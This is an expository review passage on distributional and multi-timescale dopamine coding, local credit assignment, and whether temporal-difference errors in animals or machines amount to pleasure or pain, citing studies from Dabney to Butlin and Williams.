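The TD error in the table is a single number, but dopamine neurons do not all seem to signal the same one. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) proposed that different neurons compare the same reward with different predictions, some optimistic and some pessimistic, which together describe the range of possible rewards.

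The differences can arise from one small change to the learning rule. Instead of a single learning rate, each unit has one rate for positive errors and another for negative errors:

- If δ is positive: V ← V + α⁺δ
- If δ is negative: V ← V + α⁻δ

Suppose a cue leads to 2 or 6 microlitres (µl) of water with equal probability. V stops changing on average when the upward and downward corrections balance:

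0.5 × α⁺(6 − V) = 0.5 × α⁻(V − 2)

Solving for V gives

V = 2 + 4τ, where τ = α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻)

Three units that receive exactly the same rewards then learn different values.

| Unit | α⁺ | α⁻ | Learned value | Error if 4 µl arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.02 | 0.08 | 2.8 µl | +1.2 |
| Neutral | 0.05 | 0.05 | 4 µl | 0 |
| Optimistic | 0.08 | 0.02 | 5.2 µl | −1.2 |

A 4 µl drop is better than the pessimistic unit predicted and worse than the optimistic unit predicted. If the cue had always led to 4 µl, all three units would have learned a value of 4. The spread of their predictions therefore contains information about risk that the average does not.

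Statisticians call these learned values expectiles. In *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2026) connect them to an economic theory in which people give extra weight to outcomes that fall short of expectations. A person who valued the gamble as the pessimistic unit does would weight disappointment four times as heavily as elation, and would prefer a guaranteed 3 µl to an even chance of 2 or 6 µl.

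To test for such differences, Dabney and colleagues analysed recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of water, from 0.1 to 20 µl, chosen at random. Some dopamine neurons switched from dips to bursts between the two smallest rewards, and others between the two largest. If all the neurons used the same prediction, they should all switch at the same amount, although they might differ in how strongly they fired. At 5 µl, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly above their baseline and 10 significantly below it.

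A neuron's switching point in one half of the trials predicted its switching point in the other half, with a correlation of 0.58, so the differences between neurons were not just noise. Neurons that responded more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones also tended to switch at larger rewards, as the learning rule requires. Day-to-day changes in the mice's general expectations do not seem to explain the differences, because the mice's licking did not account for the optimism of individual neurons, and one mouse had both optimistic and pessimistic neurons.

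The recordings don't show what makes a neuron optimistic. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* attributes the asymmetry to differences in how individual neurons rescale reward, so separate learning rates may not be needed to explain it.

In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2024) looked for the reward predictions themselves in the striatum. Two odours led to exactly 4 µl of water, and two others to 2 or 6 µl with equal probability. The mice licked equally for all four. Across nearly 14,000 recorded neurons, activity patterns were more alike for two odours with the same range of outcomes than for odours with different ranges. The D1 neurons mainly represented the upper end of the range and the D2 neurons the lower end.

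Destroying the dopamine supply disorganized this information about risk but left the striatum's coding of average value intact. That intact coding does not fit easily with the simple mapping, in which the striatum learns its values from dopamine signals. Other regions may send value information to the striatum, since Lowet and colleagues note that value signals are common among neurons that project there. They also acknowledge rival explanations of the dopamine data, including some in which the brain does not represent a probability distribution of rewards.

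If the distributional account is right, losing some dopamine neurons could change what an animal predicts as well as how fast it learns. Botvinick, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding*, suggest that depression may silence mainly the optimistic neurons. In the example above, losing the optimistic unit would lower the average prediction from 4 to 3.4 µl. Evidence from stressed rodents suggests that some VTA dopamine neurons fall silent, but Botvinick and colleagues call the selective loss of optimistic ones the most speculative part of their theory.

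Both the brain and some artificial networks use distributional coding, which simple TD learning lacks. Computer scientists developed the method first, and Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020) explain in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* that its success in artificial networks led them to look for it in the brain. Such methods can at least double the performance of some deep-learning systems, partly because predicting the whole distribution gives the network a richer signal for learning to represent its situation.

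### Several time horizons and several features

Individual dopamine neurons also seem to discount the future at different rates. This could help the brain separate the size of a reward from its delay, which a single value combines. For example, if two units have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 per second, the ratio of the values they assign to a single future reward depends only on its delay, and the size can then be calculated from either value.

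| Expected reward | Value with γ = 0.5 | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 drop after 1 second | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 drops after 2 seconds | 0.5 | 1.62 |

The first unit gives both prospects the same value, but the two units' values can be compared to distinguish the prospects. Doubling the number of drops doubles both units' values and leaves their ratio unchanged, so the ratio indicates the delay.

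In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (2025), Masset, Tano and colleagues trained mice with four odours that predicted water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. They analysed 50 dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area. Some responded strongly only to the odour with the shortest delay, while the responses of others fell gradually as the delay grew. The estimated discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. In 43 neurons also recorded in a virtual corridor, the estimates from the two tasks correlated at 0.45, so a neuron's discount factor may be a fairly stable property of the cell.

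This variety may explain why animals often discount steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones, which a single γ cannot produce. If the two units in the table are averaged, a reward keeps 70% of its value over the first second, 76% of what remains over the second, and 81% of what remains over the third. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, had already built a model in which many learners with different discount factors together produced this pattern.

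Dopamine signals vary partly by brain region. According to *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, these signals in rats reflect longer time horizons in the ventral striatum and shorter ones in the dorsolateral striatum. The horizons can also adapt to experience. Margarida Sousa and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in mice became more sensitive to delayed rewards when rewards usually came late, as described in the Champalimaud Foundation's *Many Possible Futures* (2025). The more optimistic neurons stayed relatively optimistic as their responses shifted. Sousa's group concluded that the neurons jointly represent how large rewards might be and when they might arrive.

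Decoding such a map does not show that the animal uses it, just as a probe can find information that a language model does not use. Sousa's group could predict the mice's anticipatory behaviour from the neural code, which is some evidence that the mice use it. But Masset and colleagues found no correlation between the discounting of individual neurons and the discounting inferred from licking.

Different dopamine neurons may also carry the parts of the error that come from different features of the situation. Suppose a mouse in a maze estimates value as the sum of two contributions, one from its position and one from the cues it has seen. As it moves forward and sees a promising cue, the first contribution rises from 0.3 to 0.4 and the second from 0.2 to 0.5. Without discounting or reward, the two errors are +0.1 and +0.3, which add up to the ordinary TD error of +0.4. One neuron could then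 appear to respond to position and another to cues, although their responses together make up that TD error.

This would help explain why dopamine neurons in mice moving through a virtual maze respond to different things along the way but mostly alike to the reward. The partial prediction errors that Liebana and colleagues found, which depended on the patch a mouse had learned to use, also fit this idea. But letting researchers choose the features makes the theory flexible, as letting them choose the states does. A convincing test would be to identify a neuron's feature in one task and use it to predict that neuron's errors in another.

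### Signals during training and during use

An animal's dopamine system keeps working after the animal has learned a task. It can change connections throughout life, and it may also influence the animal's current behaviour. *Tamping Ramping* suggests that a slow dopamine signal controls vigour, meaning how fast or hard an animal works. This signal would be roughly (1 − γ)V. If an animal earns a reward of 1 at every step and γ is 0.9, V is 10 and the signal is 1, which equals the rate of reward. When rewards come quickly, the animal loses more reward by wasting time, so it should work faster.

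The evidence for this link is mixed. In the maze experiment that first revealed dopamine ramps, the rats' running speed did not closely follow their dopamine levels, though the rats had to slow down for corners. Coddington and colleagues found that boosting dopamine at a tone did not change how fast trained mice licked.

Developers usually fix a network's weights before releasing it, after which it receives no training reward. Even during training, the reward is typically used to update the weights only after the network has acted. Butlin explains in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that such a reward makes no difference to how the network processed the input that led to it. In a mouse, by contrast, a burst of dopamine occurs while the animal is still drinking and could affect its next movement.

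After training, a network may no longer have its critic, the part that estimates value, if it had one at all. Mice seem to keep using their learned value estimates, since silencing the nucleus accumbens after training changed how their dopamine neurons responded to predicted water. But some artificial systems do too. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used a value network during games to evaluate possible future positions, although it was no longer receiving rewards or learning.

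Other systems do respond to reward while in use. In algorithm distillation, which Butlin gives as an exception, a model reads a history of observations, actions and rewards, and links the rewards to the actions that came before them. These links affect its later actions without changing its weights. Llama did something similar in a text-based task used by Demircan and colleagues.

These cases come closest to an animal learning from dopamine as it acts, but here the reward is part of the model's input, like any other text, and the model has to infer what it means. This learning also lasts only while the history remains available to the model, whereas dopamine can help make lasting changes in the connections between neurons.

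### How each connection gets its share of the error

Dopamine reaches very many connections, but each one can change only in response to the signals available at its location. In the usual account, a connection from the cortex to the striatum changes when its input has recently been active and dopamine then rises or falls. Campbell and colleagues found evidence that this effect is local. When they stimulated dopamine fibres in the lateral accumbens, responses to an odour paired with the stimulation grew there but not in the dorsal striatum.

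For a network with one layer of adjustable connections, a local rule is enough. If value is a weighted sum of inputs x, TD learning changes each weight by

Δw = αδx

This requires only the connection's own input and the shared error. With two connections in a row, the value is w₂ × w₁ × x, and the correct change to the first connection also depends on the second:

Δw₁ = αδw₂x

If x and w₁ are 1 and w₂ is −0.5, the predicted value is −0.5. If the learner then receives a reward of 0.5 and the trial ends, the error is +1 and the prediction should rise. With α at 0.1, a rule that ignores w₂ raises w₁ to 1.1, which lowers the prediction to −0.55. The correct rule lowers w₁ to 0.95, which raises the prediction to −0.475.

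Backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks, calculates how the output depends on each weight, however many layers lie between them. Group-relative training gives every token in an answer the same advantage, much as dopamine might broadcast one error to many connections, but backpropagation then uses that advantage to calculate a different change for each weight. Nobody has shown that the brain can do this with comparable precision. Even a brain that learned like the two-layer model of Liebana and colleagues would need some way to make the strength of one connection available to the other.

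Local rules can cause problems even within the striatum. *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* examines the striatum's two main types of output neuron. A rise in dopamine strengthens the recent activity of direct-pathway neurons, which promote actions, while a fall strengthens that of indirect-pathway neurons, which suppress actions.

Suppose a mouse turns left because its indirect-pathway neurons have suppressed turning right, and it finds no reward. Dopamine dips, which strengthens the neurons that were active. Next time they suppress turning right more strongly, so the mouse becomes more likely to turn left again.

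The proposed solution is that after the mouse chooses to turn left, a copy of the decision activates both the neurons that promote the turn and those that suppress it. A burst of dopamine then strengthens connections to the neurons that promote the turn, while a dip strengthens connections to those that suppress it. Recordings from the striatum support this prediction. The connections can therefore change in the right direction without backpropagation, as long as the right neurons are active when the dopamine signal arrives.

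## Whether a prediction error amounts to pleasure or pain

A positive prediction error means that an outcome was better than expected, which does not establish that it felt good. Psychologists can test how prediction errors relate to people's reports of their mood, but nobody has found a way to test whether an error in a machine has valence, the felt goodness or badness of an experience.

### Happiness defined as a TD error

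Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed that an artificial agent's happiness at each step is its temporal-difference (TD) error:

happiness = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V is the agent's own estimate, which may be wrong. Daswani and Leike treat the reward r as pleasure, distinguish pleasure from happiness, and set aside whether the agent is conscious of either.

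"A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents" (Daswani and Leike, 2015) defines happiness as the temporal-difference (TD) error rather than the reward. Adding 10 to every reward leaves an endless task essentially unchanged, but if happiness were reward, the agent would seem much happier. The TD error returns to its old size once the agent's values have adjusted to the new rewards.

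The definition also counts changes in what the agent expects from the future. In one example, an airline passenger gets a free drink just as the crew announces that the engines have failed. The drink is better than she expected, but her future now looks far worse, so she is unhappy overall. If she had already been sure the plane would crash, the announcement would change little and the drink would leave her slightly happy.

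Oddly, under Daswani and Leike's definition, an agent that knows its world perfectly has an average happiness of zero, however much reward it gets. If nothing in that world happens by chance, its happiness is zero at every step. Daswani and Leike compare this to the way people tend to return to their usual mood after winning a lottery or becoming disabled, though they admit that the definition doesn't explain why people's usual moods differ.

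Happiness can also depend on which values the agent has learned, even if its behaviour and rewards are the same. Suppose the rat in the maze has learned the junction's value for always turning right, 3.6, but still turns at random. Its error is 1 − 3.6 = −2.6 when it turns left and 0 when it turns right, so it is unhappy on average. A rat that had learned the value for turning at random, 2.3, would have an average error of zero and drink just as much water.

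If a positive prediction error amounted to pleasure, an agent whose value estimates were fixed far too low could always be happy. For example, if rewards are never negative, γ is 0.9 and the agent fixes every value at −10, its error is r + 1 at every step, which is always positive. But because its values are all the same, they give it no guidance about what to do.

### Mood during gambling

The best-known human evidence comes from *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues, 2014). In a brain scanner, 26 people each made 150 choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, they rated their current happiness with a slider. Their money grew from £20 to an average of £28.51, but their average happiness did not change significantly, going from 60 to 54 on a 100-point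 scale.

Three quantities from recent trials explained the ratings better: the certain rewards people chose, the expected values of the gambles they chose, and the prediction errors from those gambles. On average, an event's influence fell to 61% of its previous level with each trial, so a pound won five trials ago mattered 8% as much as one just won. The model explained an average of 47% of the variation in each person's ratings.

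Prediction errors had more weight than expected values in the model of happiness. Daswani and Leike report weights from the laboratory data of 0.8 for prediction errors and 0.35 for expected values.

| Gamble | Outcome | Effect of expected value | Effect of error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win £2 or nothing | £2 | +0.35 | +0.80 | +1.15 |
| Win £2 or nothing | £0 | +0.35 | −0.80 | −0.45 |
| Lose £2 or nothing | £0 | −0.35 | +0.80 | +0.45 |
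| Lose £2 or nothing | −£2 | −0.35 | −0.80 | −1.15 |

Getting nothing lowers happiness when the alternative was a win and raises it when the alternative was a loss. If the two weights were equal, the expected value would cancel out and getting nothing would not affect happiness in either case. The evidence that people judge an outcome against their expectations therefore depends on the difference between the weights.

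Rutledge and colleagues found the same pattern in 18,420 people who played a shorter version on their phones. The entry *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* in FORRT's replication database lists one preregistered replication, from 2021, which mostly confirmed the results.

These findings do not show that happiness is a TD error. When Daswani and Leike tested their definition on the phone data, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with people's ratings, compared with 0.60 for Rutledge's model and 0.59 for a model based only on recent rewards. Daswani and Leike call the result inconclusive. The TD errors in a trial add up to roughly the reward minus what the person expected beforehand, and people could expect to win very little on average in this game, so the TD-error definition and the rewards-only model made nearly the same predictions.

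The link to dopamine is also uncertain. Activity in the ventral striatum was related to later happiness ratings, but it did not significantly explain how the gambles affected those ratings. In *The Dopamine Augmenter L-DOPA Does Not Affect Positive Mood*, healthy volunteers felt no better after taking L-DOPA, which the body converts into dopamine. L-DOPA might still change how people react to particular events. In another gambling study, raising dopamine made small wins increase happiness about as much as large ones.

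### Winning and the size of the prize

Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, separated two kinds of prediction error that usually occur together. Seventy-five people did two 80-trial tasks, betting on one of two racing cars in each trial. In the stable task, the better car won 80% of the time. In the volatile task, the cars swapped their chances of winning every 20 trials. The points for a win varied at random and appeared on the screen before each bet, so the only thing people had to learn was each car's chance of winning.

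Suppose a person thinks a car has an 80% chance of winning, and it wins.

| Points for a win | Error about winning | Error about points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| 60 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 60 − 48 = 12 |

Happiness followed the error about winning more closely than the error about points. In the stable task, a model using the error about winning explained 50% of the variation in ratings, compared with 38% for a model using the error about points. In the volatile task, the figures were 44% and 39%. People took the points into account when choosing a car, so they did care about them.

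Blain and Rutledge conclude that happiness reflects what people need to learn. But people may simply have enjoyed winning, whatever the prize. A simpler model that counted only recent wins and losses fitted about as well as their best model, which included the estimated chance of winning and the prediction error. Their best model did better in the stable task and about equally well in the volatile one.

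Mood also didn't follow every change in learning. People's learning rate rose from 0.16 in the stable task to 0.47 in the volatile one, so their choices depended more on recent results, but their happiness depended on about as many past trials in both tasks.

### Wanting without liking

Mood over several minutes is different from the pleasure of a sweet taste. In the 1980s, many neuroscientists thought dopamine produced such pleasure. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) describes how his own experiments changed his mind.

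Human babies and rats react to sweetness with rhythmic tongue movements and to bitterness by gaping. Berridge used these reactions to measure "liking". When his group destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' brains, the rats no longer sought food but still reacted normally to sweet tastes. Electrical stimulation that promoted dopamine release made rats eat eagerly without increasing their "liking" reactions. Berridge concluded that dopamine produces "wanting", a motivational pull toward a reward, and not the pleasure of getting it.

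Later human studies found a similar separation. Drugs that block dopamine receptors, and diets that reduce dopamine release, reduced people's desire for more food, cocaine or heroin, but did not lower their ratings of how pleasant these were.

Different measures of pleasure can give different results. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* points out that rats given a dopamine blocker lick sugar water in shorter bursts, as they do when the sugar is diluted. This suggests that the sugar has become less pleasant. But a rat must choose to lick, so the shorter bursts could also reflect weaker motivation. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* argues that facial reactions are a better guide to liking, because the experimenter can put the taste straight into the rat's mouth.

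Even a "liking" reaction does not prove that a feeling is present. In one experiment Berridge describes, thirsty people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. They drank more after the happy faces and less after the angry ones, but reported no change in mood.

### Pleasures and pains that people expect

An injection still hurts someone who knows exactly how it will feel, and a familiar dessert can still taste good. If valence were simply TD error, perfect prediction should remove both the pain and the pleasure. Daswani and Leike avoid this problem by treating reward as pleasure. Under that treatment, however, adding 10 to every reward could turn an agent's pains into pleasures without changing the task, which is why they refused to equate happiness with reward.

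In *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, Berg (2026) argues that valence is identical to "goal-relative prediction error". He reasons that learning needs a signal for whether things went better or worse, and that nothing distinguishes such a signal from a good or bad feeling. On this view, separating the two is as pointless as separating heat from molecular motion.

Berg accepts that an agent can feel bad about a large penalty it fully expected, because the penalty still frustrates one of its goals. This undermines the claim that pleasure and pain are prediction errors. The TD error at the penalty is zero, so the bad feeling must come from comparing the outcome with the agent's goals rather than its predictions.

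Berg explains Berridge's results by proposing two kinds of valence, in which dopamine underlies the pull toward a reward and opioid systems underlie the enjoyment of it. This fits the experiments, but Berg leaves open whether enjoyment involves comparing an outcome with a goal.

### Adding a constant to the error

*Qualia Optimization* (Thomas, 2025) starts from functionalism, the view that a mental state depends on what it does, not what it is made of. If a TD error does in a program what dopamine does in a brain, and the program has experiences at all, positive errors might feel to it the way extra dopamine feels to a person. Thomas explores this as an assumption without claiming it is true.

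One could then try to measure the quality of an agent's experience by adding up its TD errors. Thomas shows why this fails. A programmer can add a constant c to the stored error and subtract it wherever the program uses that error:

stored error = r + γV(s′) − V(s) + c

V(s) ← V(s) + α(stored error − c)

The policy's update subtracts c in the same way. If c is 100, the rat's errors of +1.3 and −1.3 become 101.3 and 98.7. Every value, preference and action stays the same, but the sum of the errors over 1,000 steps rises by 100,000.

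Defining the real TD error as r + γV(s′) − V(s), whatever number the program stores, doesn't rule out an inflated total. The programmer can also add c to each stored reward and subtract it whenever the program uses the reward, so that applying the formula to the stored rewards gives an inflated total again. The stored bits don't determine which number is the true reward either. The pattern 10100100 can mean 164, −36 or 37, depending on how the program reads it.

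So either the way numbers are represented in a machine affects how it feels, or the total error doesn't measure its feelings. People who think machines could be conscious usually reject the first option, because they think feelings depend on what a system computes.

A defender could instead count an error as positive if it raises the value estimate and negative if it lowers it. The added constant would then make no difference. But the size of the error would remain arbitrary, since doubling every stored error and halving the learning rate also leaves learning unchanged.

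Thomas suggests measuring reinforcement instead, by how much more likely an action becomes. The ratio of the action's new probability to its old one does not depend on how the program stores its numbers. However, he has no general definition of reinforcement and no evidence that it matches what people feel.

### What a feeling would have to do

In 2026 Butlin took a different approach, asking what a state must do to count as a valenced experience. He proposes that it must:

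- pick out something present or imagined, such as an action, a situation or an object;
- motivate a response that treats that thing as good or bad, such as continuing or stopping an action, perhaps through learning;
- feed into further thinking and not cause an action directly, though he is less sure of this condition;
- be conscious.

A person who turns left at a junction purely because of past conditioning does not meet these conditions, because nothing in the process evaluates the turn.

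In ordinary training, the reward arrives only after a network has processed the input that led to it. Butlin concludes that the reward does not give the network a good or bad feeling about that input, because he assumes that such a feeling would have to arise during the processing. Berg would reject that assumption, because he identifies feeling with the evaluation that drives learning.

Butlin also considers deep Q-networks, which output a value for each possible action. He thinks these values are more like motivation than feeling, because they are the end result of evaluating the actions and not an input to further processing. AlphaGo's value network is a better candidate for feeling, because its evaluations of possible positions influence which move the program makes. Butlin sees no reason why feeling should require continued training, but by Berg's standard AlphaGo would feel nothing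 while playing, because it isn't learning.

Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, cautions against inferring pleasure or displeasure from AlphaGo's estimates of who is winning, since a calm chess player can keep track of this without feeling much of either. The same objection applies to estimates of success inside language models, including the functional welfare axis.

Williams points out that feelings also motivate people to change the feelings themselves. Someone with a headache may take a painkiller, which dulls the pain without removing its cause. None of the three main studies he assesses tested whether language models do anything similar. In one, models could end conversations, and they tended to do so more often in the kinds they rated as less happy. But ending a conversation also removes whatever caused the supposed feeling.

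A more direct test would let a model reduce its own activity along a supposedly bad direction while the task stayed the same. If the model did so even when this lowered its performance, that would be better evidence of a state that functions like displeasure, though it would not show that the model consciously felt anything.
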